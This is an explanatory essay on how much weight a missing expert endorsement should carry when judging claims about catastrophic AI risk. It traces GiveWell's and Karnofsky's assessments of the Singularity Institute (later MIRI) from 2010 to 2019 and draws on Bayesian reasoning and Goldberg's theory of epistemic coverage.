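# How to weigh the absence of prominent expert endorsement when assessing AI risk claims

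## What does it mean to say that AI risk claims lack expert endorsement?

AI risk claims are claims that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The statistician I. J. Good put forward the underlying idea in 1965, when he argued that a machine better than humans at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". When the philosopher David Chalmers examined the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), he found that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had largely ignored it, and that most of the discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops.

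That neglect let doubters argue that if this danger were real, eminent experts would say so, and since they do not, it is probably not real. People commonly reason this way about matters they cannot check themselves, and they are often right to. But the argument leaves open which danger the speaker means, what counts as saying so, and who counts as an eminent expert.

### Three claims

The general claim is that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe or extinction, and that this risk deserves work now. The strong claim is that catastrophe is the likely or default result of building AI far more capable than humans. The organisational claim is that a particular group's work on AI risk is sound and worth supporting. In the early years that group was usually the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute (SI or SIAI).

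Someone can accept the general claim and reject the other two without contradiction. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell did so. In a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" which deserved serious discussion, but that he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. When asked in January 2012 whether he had changed his mind, he said he still stood by every point. Later that year, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he also disputed the strong claim. He agreed that letting loose an all-powerful artificial agent would very likely end in disaster, but he thought AI would by default take the form of tools that display answers for people to use.

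Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had once held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, published his objections in an October 2010 essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies carried on its site. He agreed that advanced AI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he rejected what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that building such a system without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He supported most of the Singularity Institute's work and remained one of its advisors.

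His essay also shows that the number of experts who endorse a claim about AI risk depends on how strong the claim is. Goertzel names the philosopher Nick Bostrom as someone who regards advanced AI as a potential existential risk. He also lists Bostrom, with the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among people who knew the Institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea. A tally of experts who "back AI risk" would therefore include Bostrom only if it counted support for the general claim. This is Goertzel's report of their opinions, and he was arguing a case.

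Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can deserve work even if some people exaggerate it.

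Even the strong claim has more than one version. Its best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a largely friendly review, criticizes the book for switching between two theses as if they were the same. One is that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with techniques like those available today; the other drops the condition about techniques. The review is sympathetic to something like the first thesis. Endorsing that thesis does not commit an expert to the second, which is the claim in the book's title.

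The organisational claim is also complicated by the fact that organisations change, so a refusal to endorse a group in 2010 is evidence about the group as it was that year. *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a post critical of the Institute, now opens with a note from February 2014 that its criticisms no longer apply to MIRI as it then stood.

### What counts as saying so

An endorsement here means a public, attributable statement that a particular claim is true or that a particular organisation deserves support. Dissent is a public statement that a claim is false, exaggerated or badly supported, and silence is the absence of any public statement either way. "No endorsement" covers both silence and dissent, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

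Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, rejects the general claim, so saying that he "has not endorsed" it would be true but would badly understate his view. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gathers experts' estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It puts LeCun at 0%, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. The figures come from a list on the website of PauseAI, a campaign group, and are guesses given in interviews and posts, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but the positions are clear enough.

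When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the Institute's staff, he told them that the more famous people who ought to know better mostly seemed to ignore their arguments, while the people he knew personally and thought best placed to judge disagreed, for much the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had some loose connection with the Institute, such as speaking at its annual Singularity Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. A conference talk commits the speaker to very little, and Goertzel, who had spoken at the Summits himself, praised the Institute for inviting people who disagreed with it.

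Private agreement is harder to see, because an expert who believes a claim may never say so, or may say so where few people hear. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor to the Institute, gave Karnofsky an example in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) recorded. According to Tallinn, Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead developer of general AI at Google, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Anyone who neither attended nor read the transcript would have counted Looks as silent. Similarly, Karnofsky learned of Tallinn's own support only when the Institute's staff brought it up. An observer who has seen no endorsements therefore knows only that none reached them, which is weaker evidence than knowing that none were made.

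Some people also reject a claim without examining it. Karnofsky's 2010 post calls it a shame that many people "laugh off" discussion of AI risk. Laughing a claim off sounds like dissent, but the opinion of someone who never looked at the argument is little more informative than silence. One possible reason for this reaction is the subject's speculative flavour, which Chalmers suspected had put academics off. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a blog post of the same period, argues that listeners disbelieved grand claims about saving the world because they took them as a bid for status.

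In Field's survey, the respondents least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. Some experts may be dismissing what they have not read, but the result fits equally well with experts finding the premise implausible and reasonably not reading further. The response rate of about 10% is another reason to interpret the result cautiously.

### Prominent in what?

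"Prominent" can mean eminent in AI, eminent in some other field, or merely famous. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, are eminent in AI. Their endorsement is informative about how learning systems behave and how fast they may improve, but less so about the parts of the argument that concern politics, economics or the nature of goals. Skill in machine learning also doesn't guarantee familiarity with the case for AI risk. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

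Chalmers, an eminent philosopher, judged the argument for an intelligence explosion worth taking seriously and counted an end to the human race among the explosion's potential dangers. His training equips him to say whether the argument's conclusion follows from its premises. But he was making an informed outsider's guess when he said that human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, and that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

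The investor Peter Thiel's standing came mainly from fame and wealth. According to the Institute's staff, he had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it received in the year before Karnofsky's interview. The gift shows that a successful person thought the Institute worth funding, for whatever reason, but it is almost no evidence about whether superhuman AI would be dangerous. How a famous person reached a view can matter more than the fame. The staff also told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. If so, his support reflected some inquiry as well as his own impression, though its value depends on whom he asked.

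### Why an absence counts at all

The step from "they do not say so" to "it is probably not real" is a step in probability, and Bayes' rule makes it exact. For a claim *H* and an observation *D*, the rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid D)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The odds on the claim after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

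*You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) uses the example of someone who thinks the keys may be on the bookshelf, looks, and sees only books. Suppose the odds that the keys are there start at 1 to 1, and a careful look would miss them one time in ten. If the keys are not there, the searcher is certain to see none. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1, which lowers the odds to 1 to 10 and the probability from 50% to about 9%. If the searcher only glances from the doorway and would miss the keys nine times in ten, the ratio is 0.9 and the probability drops to about 47%. If nobody looks, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* makes the same distinction about the claim "there is no evidence of Bigfoot," which might mean that explorers searched and failed to find him or that no one ever searched.

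If an expert's endorsement would be evidence for a claim, the absence of that endorsement must count against the claim, at least slightly. Yudkowsky explains why in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). Before finding out whether an endorsement exists, a person's probability for the claim is a weighted average of the probability they would hold after seeing one and the probability they would hold after seeing none. An average lies between the values it averages, so if an endorsement would raise the probability, its absence must lower it.

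An expert's silence can lower the probability of a claim far less than an endorsement would raise it. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. The table shows this with invented numbers, for a claim that starts at 20% and one eminent expert who seldom speaks in public about anything.

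| What the expert does | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses it | 5% | 1% | 5 | 55.6% |
| Does not endorse it | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 19.3% |
| – stays silent | 90% | 79% | 1.14 | 22.2% |
| – dissents | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 5.9% |

An endorsement would nearly triple the probability, while its absence would lower it by less than one percentage point. A missing endorsement would matter much more if the expert comments on everything. If such an expert would endorse the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 18% of the time when it is false, an endorsement would raise the probability by the same amount as before, but a missing one would cut it from 20% to about 3%.

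The two indented rows separate silence from dissent. Here silence slightly favours the claim, because the invented expert is fairly likely to denounce a false claim and did not. Defenders of AI risk claims can argue in the same way that nobody has refuted them, but their argument, like the sceptic's, depends on whether experts would have bothered to speak up. Karnofsky told the Institute's staff in 2011 that he had seen few knockdown answers to their arguments, and added that this might be because the people best placed to answer were ignoring them.

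Advocates and sceptics also have to apply the rule consistently. Yudkowsky's example is Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, who told a congressional hearing in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. Sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, so its absence could not also be evidence of one. Similarly, an advocate who cites Hinton's support as a reason to worry has to grant that the lack of such support in 2010 was some reason, however slight, to worry less, and a sceptic who dismisses his support as worthless cannot hold its earlier absence against the claim.

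Few prominent experts endorsed AI risk claims around 2010, but by 2026 such endorsement is common. Hinton and Bengio argue publicly that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and in May 2023 many of the field's most notable scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement supports the general claim but does not commit its signatories to either of the other two, so it now matters which claim an expert has endorsed and who the expert is.

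## Why did GiveWell count missing endorsements against an AI risk organisation?

In 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky heard about the Singularity Institute and its fear that a powerful AI would have goals at odds with human values. He could follow the basic logic and thought the subject deserved more attention, but he felt unqualified to judge whether the Institute's ideas were important, so he looked at who else believed them. In 2016 he wrote *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker he ran that had grown out of GiveWell. He recalled in it that the Institute's lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise had seemed to him "the most important data point about it".

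Another outsider, Alexander Kruel (2010), reasoned the same way. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, he asked the Institute's supporters on the web forum Less Wrong why people like Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil were not using all their influence to warn the public, or at least giving the Institute everything they had. He also asked why AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, were not worried enough to signal their support. Like Karnofsky, Kruel said he lacked the education to judge the arguments, and he was troubled that no third party seemed to have examined them.

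Kruel set a high bar, since a person can think a risk serious without giving away all their money. He also grouped together people whose lack of support meant different things. Hanson knew the arguments, having debated Yudkowsky at length, and disagreed with him, but Kruel gave no sign of knowing whether Minsky had ever read them. Yudkowsky replied that Kruel was unrealistic about what it takes to get scientists to read and review very long arguments, because they would gain no prestige from it. That is a good explanation of why strangers kept quiet, but it doesn't explain why Hanson disagreed. Kruel later put his questions to researchers directly.

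### What Karnofsky asked for in 2011

Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011 to work out whether to tell its existing donors to keep giving or stop. The Institute was not asking GiveWell to recommend it. Karnofsky told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views. He suspected that their particular work would not help, but he gave that intuition little weight because he knew so little about AI research. He gave more weight to the silence and disagreement of people who should know more than he did, and to how few impressive people had explicitly endorsed the Institute.

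He would also have accepted evidence other than endorsements. He told the staff that his view of the Institute depended on whether it had people with rare insight and ability, and that such people ought to be able to produce something outsiders could recognise, such as a patent or a commercially viable invention. If they understood general intelligence unusually well, he suggested, they could build better speech recognition or translation software along the way. A qualified person's endorsement would have served the same purpose, because a donor who could not assess the work would have known that it had impressed someone who could.

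The staff answered that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had begun a programming language called Flare and then decided it was the wrong problem. They also said that publishing techniques useful for building general AI might be dangerous. If so, the Institute had a good reason for having little to show, but a donor cannot tell a group withholding valuable work from one that has none. Karnofsky thought they were probably making the wrong choice, since harmless products would bring them money and prestige.

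The staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as endorsers. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might help change his mind, and the two spoke in May. The transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) shows how much the Institute's best endorser was prepared to endorse. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". As a lifelong programmer, he vouched that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. But he said that he knew little of their research output, and that their most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem in the first place.

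Tallinn therefore strongly supported the general claim and spoke warmly of the Institute's people, but he said little about the quality of their research. He also passed on a remark from Moshe Looks of Google that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. This remark has the same limit, because Looks was recommending a thinker, while Karnofsky was asking about a team and a plan.

Tallinn also said that, based on his conversations, AI developers were not necessarily aware of the issues the Institute raised. This explains their silence better than anything the staff had offered, but it weakens the evidence from his fruitless search for a rebuttal. People who have never thought about a problem are unlikely to have a rebuttal ready, so if he had asked developers like these, their failure to produce one would be weak evidence that none exists.

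Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, raised a more specific doubt on the same call. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to whatever actually happened. When Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that their efforts would set it off. A donor can learn more from an objection like this than from the silence of many experts, because the Institute can try to answer it and the donor can judge the answer.

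### The argument of 2012

Karnofsky had long suspected that his objections were a layman's misunderstandings. By May 2012, after many conversations with the Institute's supporters and with non-supporters who he thought understood the issues, he had decided that the objections were relevant and that the Institute had not answered them. He divided his criticism into two parts, one about the arguments and one about the organisation.

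He made three main objections to the arguments, none of which depends on who had endorsed the Institute. First, an all-powerful AI designed to be "Friendly" would still be extremely dangerous, because even a small mistake in its goals, or in the theory behind them, could be fatal and nobody could test the theory beforehand. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the design. Second, the Institute had neglected the difference between an AI that acts and a tool that only reports. Third, the Institute's work would matter only if AI developed in a rather specific way, with a sudden jump to general intelligence that left earlier theory relevant.

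"Lack of impressive endorsements" came in the other part, in a list of reasons to doubt the Institute's general competence. The list also included weak arguments, a poor record of testing itself, and the theft of $118,803 in a year when the budget was $541,080. Set out as premises, the argument about endorsements runs:

1. If the Institute's claims are true, the stakes are enormous.
2. An organisation that argued well for claims with such stakes ought to be able to win impressive endorsements.
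3. The Institute has won few.
4. So it has probably not argued its case well, which counts against its competence.

The conclusion is about the organisation, and it could be correct even if AI were as dangerous as the Institute believed, because a weak organisation can make a true claim. Doubts about an organisation's competence are enough reason for a donor to hold back. Karnofsky wrote that he would be extremely wary of funding a group whose competence seemed poor, even if he fully accepted its mission and knew of no other group pursuing it.

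He also saw seeking endorsements as a form of discipline. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count them, but a group trying to prevent a disaster decades away gets very little feedback on its work. Persuading qualified sceptics is one of the few tests available to it. Karnofsky wrote that when others rejected the Institute's arguments, it often seemed to blame their inferior rationality rather than sharpen or re-examine the arguments.

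Supporters pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and Kurzweil. He replied that he had found no on-record statement from either man agreeing with the Institute's specific views, and that after watching them speak at its Singularity Summits, he suspected they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in all fields, which is hard to square with believing that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky guessed that they might support the Institute for the sake of the Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology.

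Clear public statements from both men endorsing the Institute's arguments and the importance of its theory of Friendly AI would have moved him "somewhat". He was right to ask for firmer evidence, because he had only an impression of their opinions from their talks.

### The missing rebuttal

Karnofsky's 2016 account shows that he had drawn a bolder conclusion from missing endorsements than his 2012 post suggests, where endorsements seem to matter only as a sign of competence. He had assumed that the more important a topic was, the more likely it was that some community of credentialed experts knew it deeply. If the relevant experts did not endorse the Institute, he thought the easiest explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them.

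He even thought he knew the main counterargument. Friends in technical fields often found the idea of tool AI intuitive, and the Institute's supporters had no good reply to it, so he came to think that experts might have it in mind without saying so. He therefore argued for his second objection, which was about tool AI, on its merits and also used it to explain the experts' silence.

Unlike the inference about competence, this one bears on whether the Institute's claims were true. It also needs a stronger assumption. To infer incompetence, one has to assume only that a good advocate can win over some impressive people. To infer a hidden rebuttal, one has to assume that experts have studied the claim, found it unconvincing and kept their reasons to themselves.

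### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's Executive Director since November 2011, conceded in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that the complaint about endorsements was generally true, although the new donations page had three "celebrity endorsements". He said that, as far as he knew, the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements but was now trying harder.

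This weakens the case for a hidden rebuttal. If nobody has asked the experts, the lack of a public statement is weak evidence of what they would have answered. It is a weaker defence of the Institute's competence, because making no serious effort to win the support of qualified people was itself a failing. One of the Institute's main goals was to raise awareness of AI risk, and in 2011 its staff had told Karnofsky that they were working to gain more prestigious affiliations.

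Muehlhauser agreed that Karnofsky's complaints about the Institute's past organisational competence were largely correct and that its arguments were often vague. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he listed what the Institute had lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan and a working database of its donors. Experts would not have known about the missing database, so it doesn't explain why they stayed away, but the vague arguments might well have put them off. To that extent, the missing endorsements were evidence of a real weakness.

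He also cited a textbook discussion that he considered more impressive than the celebrities. The latest edition of the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gave about three and a half pages to AI risk and Friendly AI. It discussed the work of Yudkowsky and of Steve Omohundro, another researcher associated with the Institute, but left out the larger and older academic field of machine ethics. This was not an endorsement, since textbooks discuss many ideas that their authors do not accept. But Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the book, would publicly agree within a few years that value alignment, meaning giving AI systems goals that match human values, was a problem. A donor who looked only for endorsements in 2012 would have missed this early sign that an eminent researcher took the subject seriously.

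### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky became less confident that a hidden rebuttal existed in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. In January 2014 he and his colleagues started a brief investigation and spoke to a few AI researchers. By June he guessed that the field had neglected a problem that action might help with, and that its inaction was not due to justified confidence.

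The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it was a clearer and more careful version of a message very similar to the one the Institute, by then called MIRI, had been promoting without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, the book received much favourable attention, and Russell agreed with its central concern. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

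That last report is the most damaging to his old theory, since researchers could hardly have been withholding a rebuttal to arguments they had never encountered. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. By early 2015, reports from the conference had convinced him that his guess about strong, unspoken counterarguments was false. He thought the open letter that followed it was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

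Karnofsky's new explanation, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), was that no mainstream field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The subject mixed technical and social questions, did not bear directly on any recognisable near-term problem, and did not belong naturally to any branch of computer science. He had been relying on what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls coverage, a community's readiness to discover and report facts of a given kind, but no community was providing it.

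Promoters of almost any fringe theory can say that no established field studies it, so this explanation needs evidence. Karnofsky had some, because he had asked what AI researchers thought and had heard few reasons for their views. But this evidence was informal, and much of it came from friends describing their colleagues. And when he judged the published criticisms of *Superintelligence* unconvincing, he was relying on his own assessment of the arguments, which he had once thought himself unqualified to make.

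Other things also influenced him. He had learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and now thought agents might be easier to build than tools. MIRI had become better run. He had also come to view effective altruism more favourably. Many members of this movement to find the most effective ways to do good cared about AI risk. He wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

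He decided that he should be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument was invalid. He should also investigate important but strange ideas sooner, and require less proof before concluding that experts had simply not engaged with them. He still would not bet on such an idea without investigating it thoroughly.

### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk before it funded MIRI. In 2015 it decided to add money to a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute. According to its *Future of Life Institute grant*, Amodei, by then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the first round of applications, and the $6 million available would have left a number of promising proposals unfunded. A funder could act on the general claim about AI risk without taking a position on MIRI.

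Open Philanthropy then made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in August 2016. MIRI (2016) announced it on 6 September as the largest grant it had received to date, the same day Karnofsky published his account of changing his mind. Open Philanthropy made the grant despite what it called strong reservations about MIRI's research, so the grant is not proof that Karnofsky now accepted MIRI's case in full.

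Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate, so it set up an extensive review of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered its best. All five belonged to MIRI's main programme, Agent Foundations, which looked for the mathematical principles behind reliable goal-directed systems. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), technical advisers thought the programme had limited potential to reduce AI risk compared with other lines of research. There was also a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are built with deep learning, so that condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2016.

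Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway, partly because MIRI had been early in setting out the value alignment problem and partly because its research might improve. It judged MIRI worth supporting even though it doubted that MIRI's main research programme was a good approach.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, an increase from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that it had not given more the first time partly because it had doubts about the research, and partly because it feared a large grant might signal a stronger endorsement than was warranted, especially as it had made few other grants in the area. Karnofsky had once looked for meaning in other people's failure to endorse the Institute, but his own organisation had limited its support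 partly because of what outsiders might read into it. Other potential endorsers may have held back for the same reason.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years and said its view of the basic case for and against had changed little. The three grants came to about $6.9 million, a large sum from a funder that had never endorsed MIRI's research without qualification.

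### Which premises held up

Nobody in the exchange disputed that the stakes would be enormous if the Institute was right, and Muehlhauser granted that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements. The argument depends on the second premise, that a well-argued case would have won them.

The reception of *Superintelligence* partly supports that premise. By Karnofsky's account, Bostrom's message was close to the Institute's, and people listened when Bostrom stated it more clearly. That fits the theory that the Institute had been a poor advocate for a decent case. But Bostrom also had a post at Oxford and a stronger academic reputation, and his book came out as excitement about deep learning was growing. Any of these could have won him attention that the Institute would not have got with the same words.

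Karnofsky expected even a clearer version of the argument to fail. If he had thought that poor argument was the main reason for the missing endorsements, he should have expected a clearer version to do well, so his forecast suggests that he put more faith in the hidden rebuttal than in the argument about competence. The rebuttal never appeared. Muehlhauser did support the argument about competence by agreeing that the Institute had been badly run and that its writing was often unclear, but Karnofsky had direct evidence of both and hardly needed the missing endorsements to show it.

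Many eminent researchers have since said publicly that AI could be catastrophic, which counts against reading their earlier silence as a sign that they had good reasons to disagree. It does not show that Karnofsky was wrong to withhold a recommendation in 2012, because he already accepted the general claim that AI could be catastrophic and his doubts were about the organisation.

The 2016 review is better evidence about the organisation, because the reviewers studied particular pieces of its work. Their doubts resemble part of Karnofsky's third objection. In 2012 he predicted that the Institute's early theory would not fit the kind of AI people eventually built, and four years later the advisers had much the same worry about Agent Foundations and deep learning. He had also given odds of more than 90% that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless,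 irrelevant or unimportant, but he had given up that part of the objection by 2015, when he regarded value alignment as a real risk.

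## When does expert silence count as evidence?

Karnofsky treated the silence of AI researchers as a sign that they had a good rebuttal. People reason in a similar way every day when they dismiss a surprising claim because they think they would have heard about it already if it were true. In his book *Relying on Others* (2010), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg worked out when this reasoning is sound. He later used the thought as the title of an essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

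### Goldberg's five conditions

Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, illustrates the idea with examples of people knowing things that nobody has told them. Someone who has had the radio on for the past 20 minutes knows that there is no protest in the city centre. Someone who watched last night's sports news knows that Lionel Messi has not signed for Real Madrid. Each reasons from two premises: they remember no report of the event, and they would have received one if it had happened. The silence supplies only the first premise, so the second needs separate support.

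Goldberg gave five conditions which together are enough to make the conclusion knowledge:

1. A source exists. Some group in the observer's community tends to report on matters of this kind, as a radio newsroom reports on protests.
2. The source covers such matters reliably. It finds out most of what happens in its area and makes it public. A station that broadcasts only music and traffic news does not cover protests.
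3. Enough time has passed. Twenty minutes is long enough for a radio station to notice a march, but far too short for scientists to learn whether a new drug causes cancer.
4. The source has been silent. The observer has come across no report.
5. The observer would have received a report. A listener who turned the radio off an hour ago can conclude nothing from having heard nothing.

Silence can be evidence even when it isn't strong enough to give us knowledge. If a newsroom reports only half of all protests, a listener can't know from its silence that there is no protest, but the silence still makes one less likely. Silence is not evidence only when a report would be just as unlikely whether the claim was true or false, as with the lost keys when nobody looks for them.

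Palermos agrees that people gain knowledge in this way, but he thinks Goldberg understates how much depends on the individual. Communities differ in what they report, so two people who reason well but live in different communities will expect to hear about different things. A person whose expectations do not fit their community will draw bad conclusions from its silence. Karnofsky's early assumption that some community of experts must know the subject deeply is reasonable for heart disease or air safety, but it did not fit AI risk.

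### From silence to disbelief

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, combine the conditions about the source, its reliability and the passage of time into a single coverage condition. They also speak of a source "tracking" the facts, where Goldberg speaks of it investigating them, so that their account fits eyesight as well as newspapers. They then express good coverage as an equivalence. Let *E*(*p*) mean that the observer has evidence for *p* through relying on the source. Where coverage is good, it holds for a high proportion of statements that

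$$E(p) \leftrightarrow p$$

Suppose the observer has no evidence for *p*. By the equivalence, *p* is false, so its negation is true. Applying the equivalence to the negation then gives the observer evidence that *p* is false:

$$\neg E(p) \rightarrow \neg p \rightarrow E(\neg p)$$

Under good coverage, lacking enough evidence to justify believing in a danger is equivalent to having enough evidence to justify believing that the danger does not exist. This goes much further than Yudkowsky's point that a missing endorsement must count at least slightly against a claim. But the proof assumes good coverage, and Pedersen and Kallestrup accept that there may be subjects for which nothing like the equivalence could hold. Applied to the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, the equivalence assumes that experts would have supplied evidence of the danger if it were real, and a sceptic who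 argues from their silence has to show that this assumption is true.

Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, says that a person can gain knowledge from ignorance if they know independently that they would have heard otherwise. An observer therefore needs independent evidence that AI researchers examined the argument. Their silence alone cannot show that they examined it and found it wanting, because they would have been just as silent if they had never looked at it.

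The philosopher Axel Gelfert adds that news must spread beyond whoever discovers it first, a requirement he calls "epistemic penetration". A national news agency often relies on a global one, which relies on reporters in the field, and any of them can fail to pass the news on. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree that this spread is necessary but think their coverage condition already implies it. For AI risk, the chain might run from a specialist to an eminent colleague, then to a journalist and the public. Moshe Looks's praise of Yudkowsky reached Karnofsky because Tallinn happened to repeat it on a call.

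### Objections that experts leave unanswered

Unlike a protest, which a reporter can see, the case for AI risk is an argument, and experts who hear it may decide that it does not deserve a reply. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) extends Goldberg's account to arguments that experts leave unanswered. Levy was replying to the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who argued in 2025 that people are entitled to trust experts only if the experts publicly answer objections, including bad ones, because outsiders cannot tell which objections are bad. Levy points out that outsiders who cannot judge an objection cannot judge the answer either, so watching experts reply would not help them. He thinks outsiders can often assume that experts would have dealt with the objection by now if it were any good.

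To rely on that thought, a person must be justified in believing three things:

1. If the objection had been worth addressing, the experts would have addressed it.
2. If it had been good enough to change expert opinion, it would have done so.
3. If expert opinion had changed, the person would have heard.

Silence counts as evidence against a claim only if people would have heard about the claim were it true. Levy imagines a video which claims that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees Celsius, when the official range is 2.5 to 4. A viewer cannot dismiss the video on the grounds that they would have heard about the change, because no newspaper would report so small a revision. Nor would they necessarily have heard about a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. Levy concludes that this reasoning protects only the broad outlines of beliefs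 that are central to public policy and to the decisions laypeople make.

In 2011, a lack of news coverage was weak evidence about what experts thought of AI risk. The subject would have mattered enormously if the arguments were right, but few people were interested in it, and journalists report what interests people. If a dozen AI researchers had quietly come to share the Singularity Institute's worries that year, most newspaper readers would never have known.

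Levy supports the first two beliefs by arguing that anyone justified in thinking the experts reliable is also justified in holding those beliefs. This argument works well for climate scientists on the climate, but it cannot be applied to a question that has no recognised experts, and Karnofsky concluded in 2016 that the risks of advanced AI were such a question.

Levy also admits that people can wrongly believe they are covered. Dismissing a good objection to bad science may feel the same as dismissing a bad objection to good science. Being confident that one would have heard is therefore not proof, and the remedy is to find out what the experts have actually done, as Karnofsky eventually did.

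Coverage is attractive because it saves effort. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, describes it as a way of closing an argument with minimal discussion. Ryan (2021), in *Fake news, epistemic coverage and trust*, argues that people who do not trust the media to report newsworthy events accept fake news more easily, because a story's absence from the news no longer gives them a reason to reject it. Similarly, someone who decides that AI researchers would keep quiet about any danger can no longer reject even a wild claim about AI on the ground that no researcher supports it.

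### The conditions in 2011

Plenty of people did AI research in 2011, but on Goldberg's account, silence is evidence only if there is a group that tends to report on the matter in question. An AI researcher's job was to make systems work, and no established profession had the ongoing job of finding out whether far more capable systems would be dangerous. The people who had taken on that question were mostly at the Singularity Institute or in Bostrom's circle at Oxford, and they had already reported a danger. A sceptic could reasonably set their reports aside and ask for independent support, but then had to say which independent group was examining the claim.

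Few AI researchers seem to have known the arguments, judging by what Tallinn and Karnofsky's friends in the field reported, and researchers cannot evaluate a claim they have not read.

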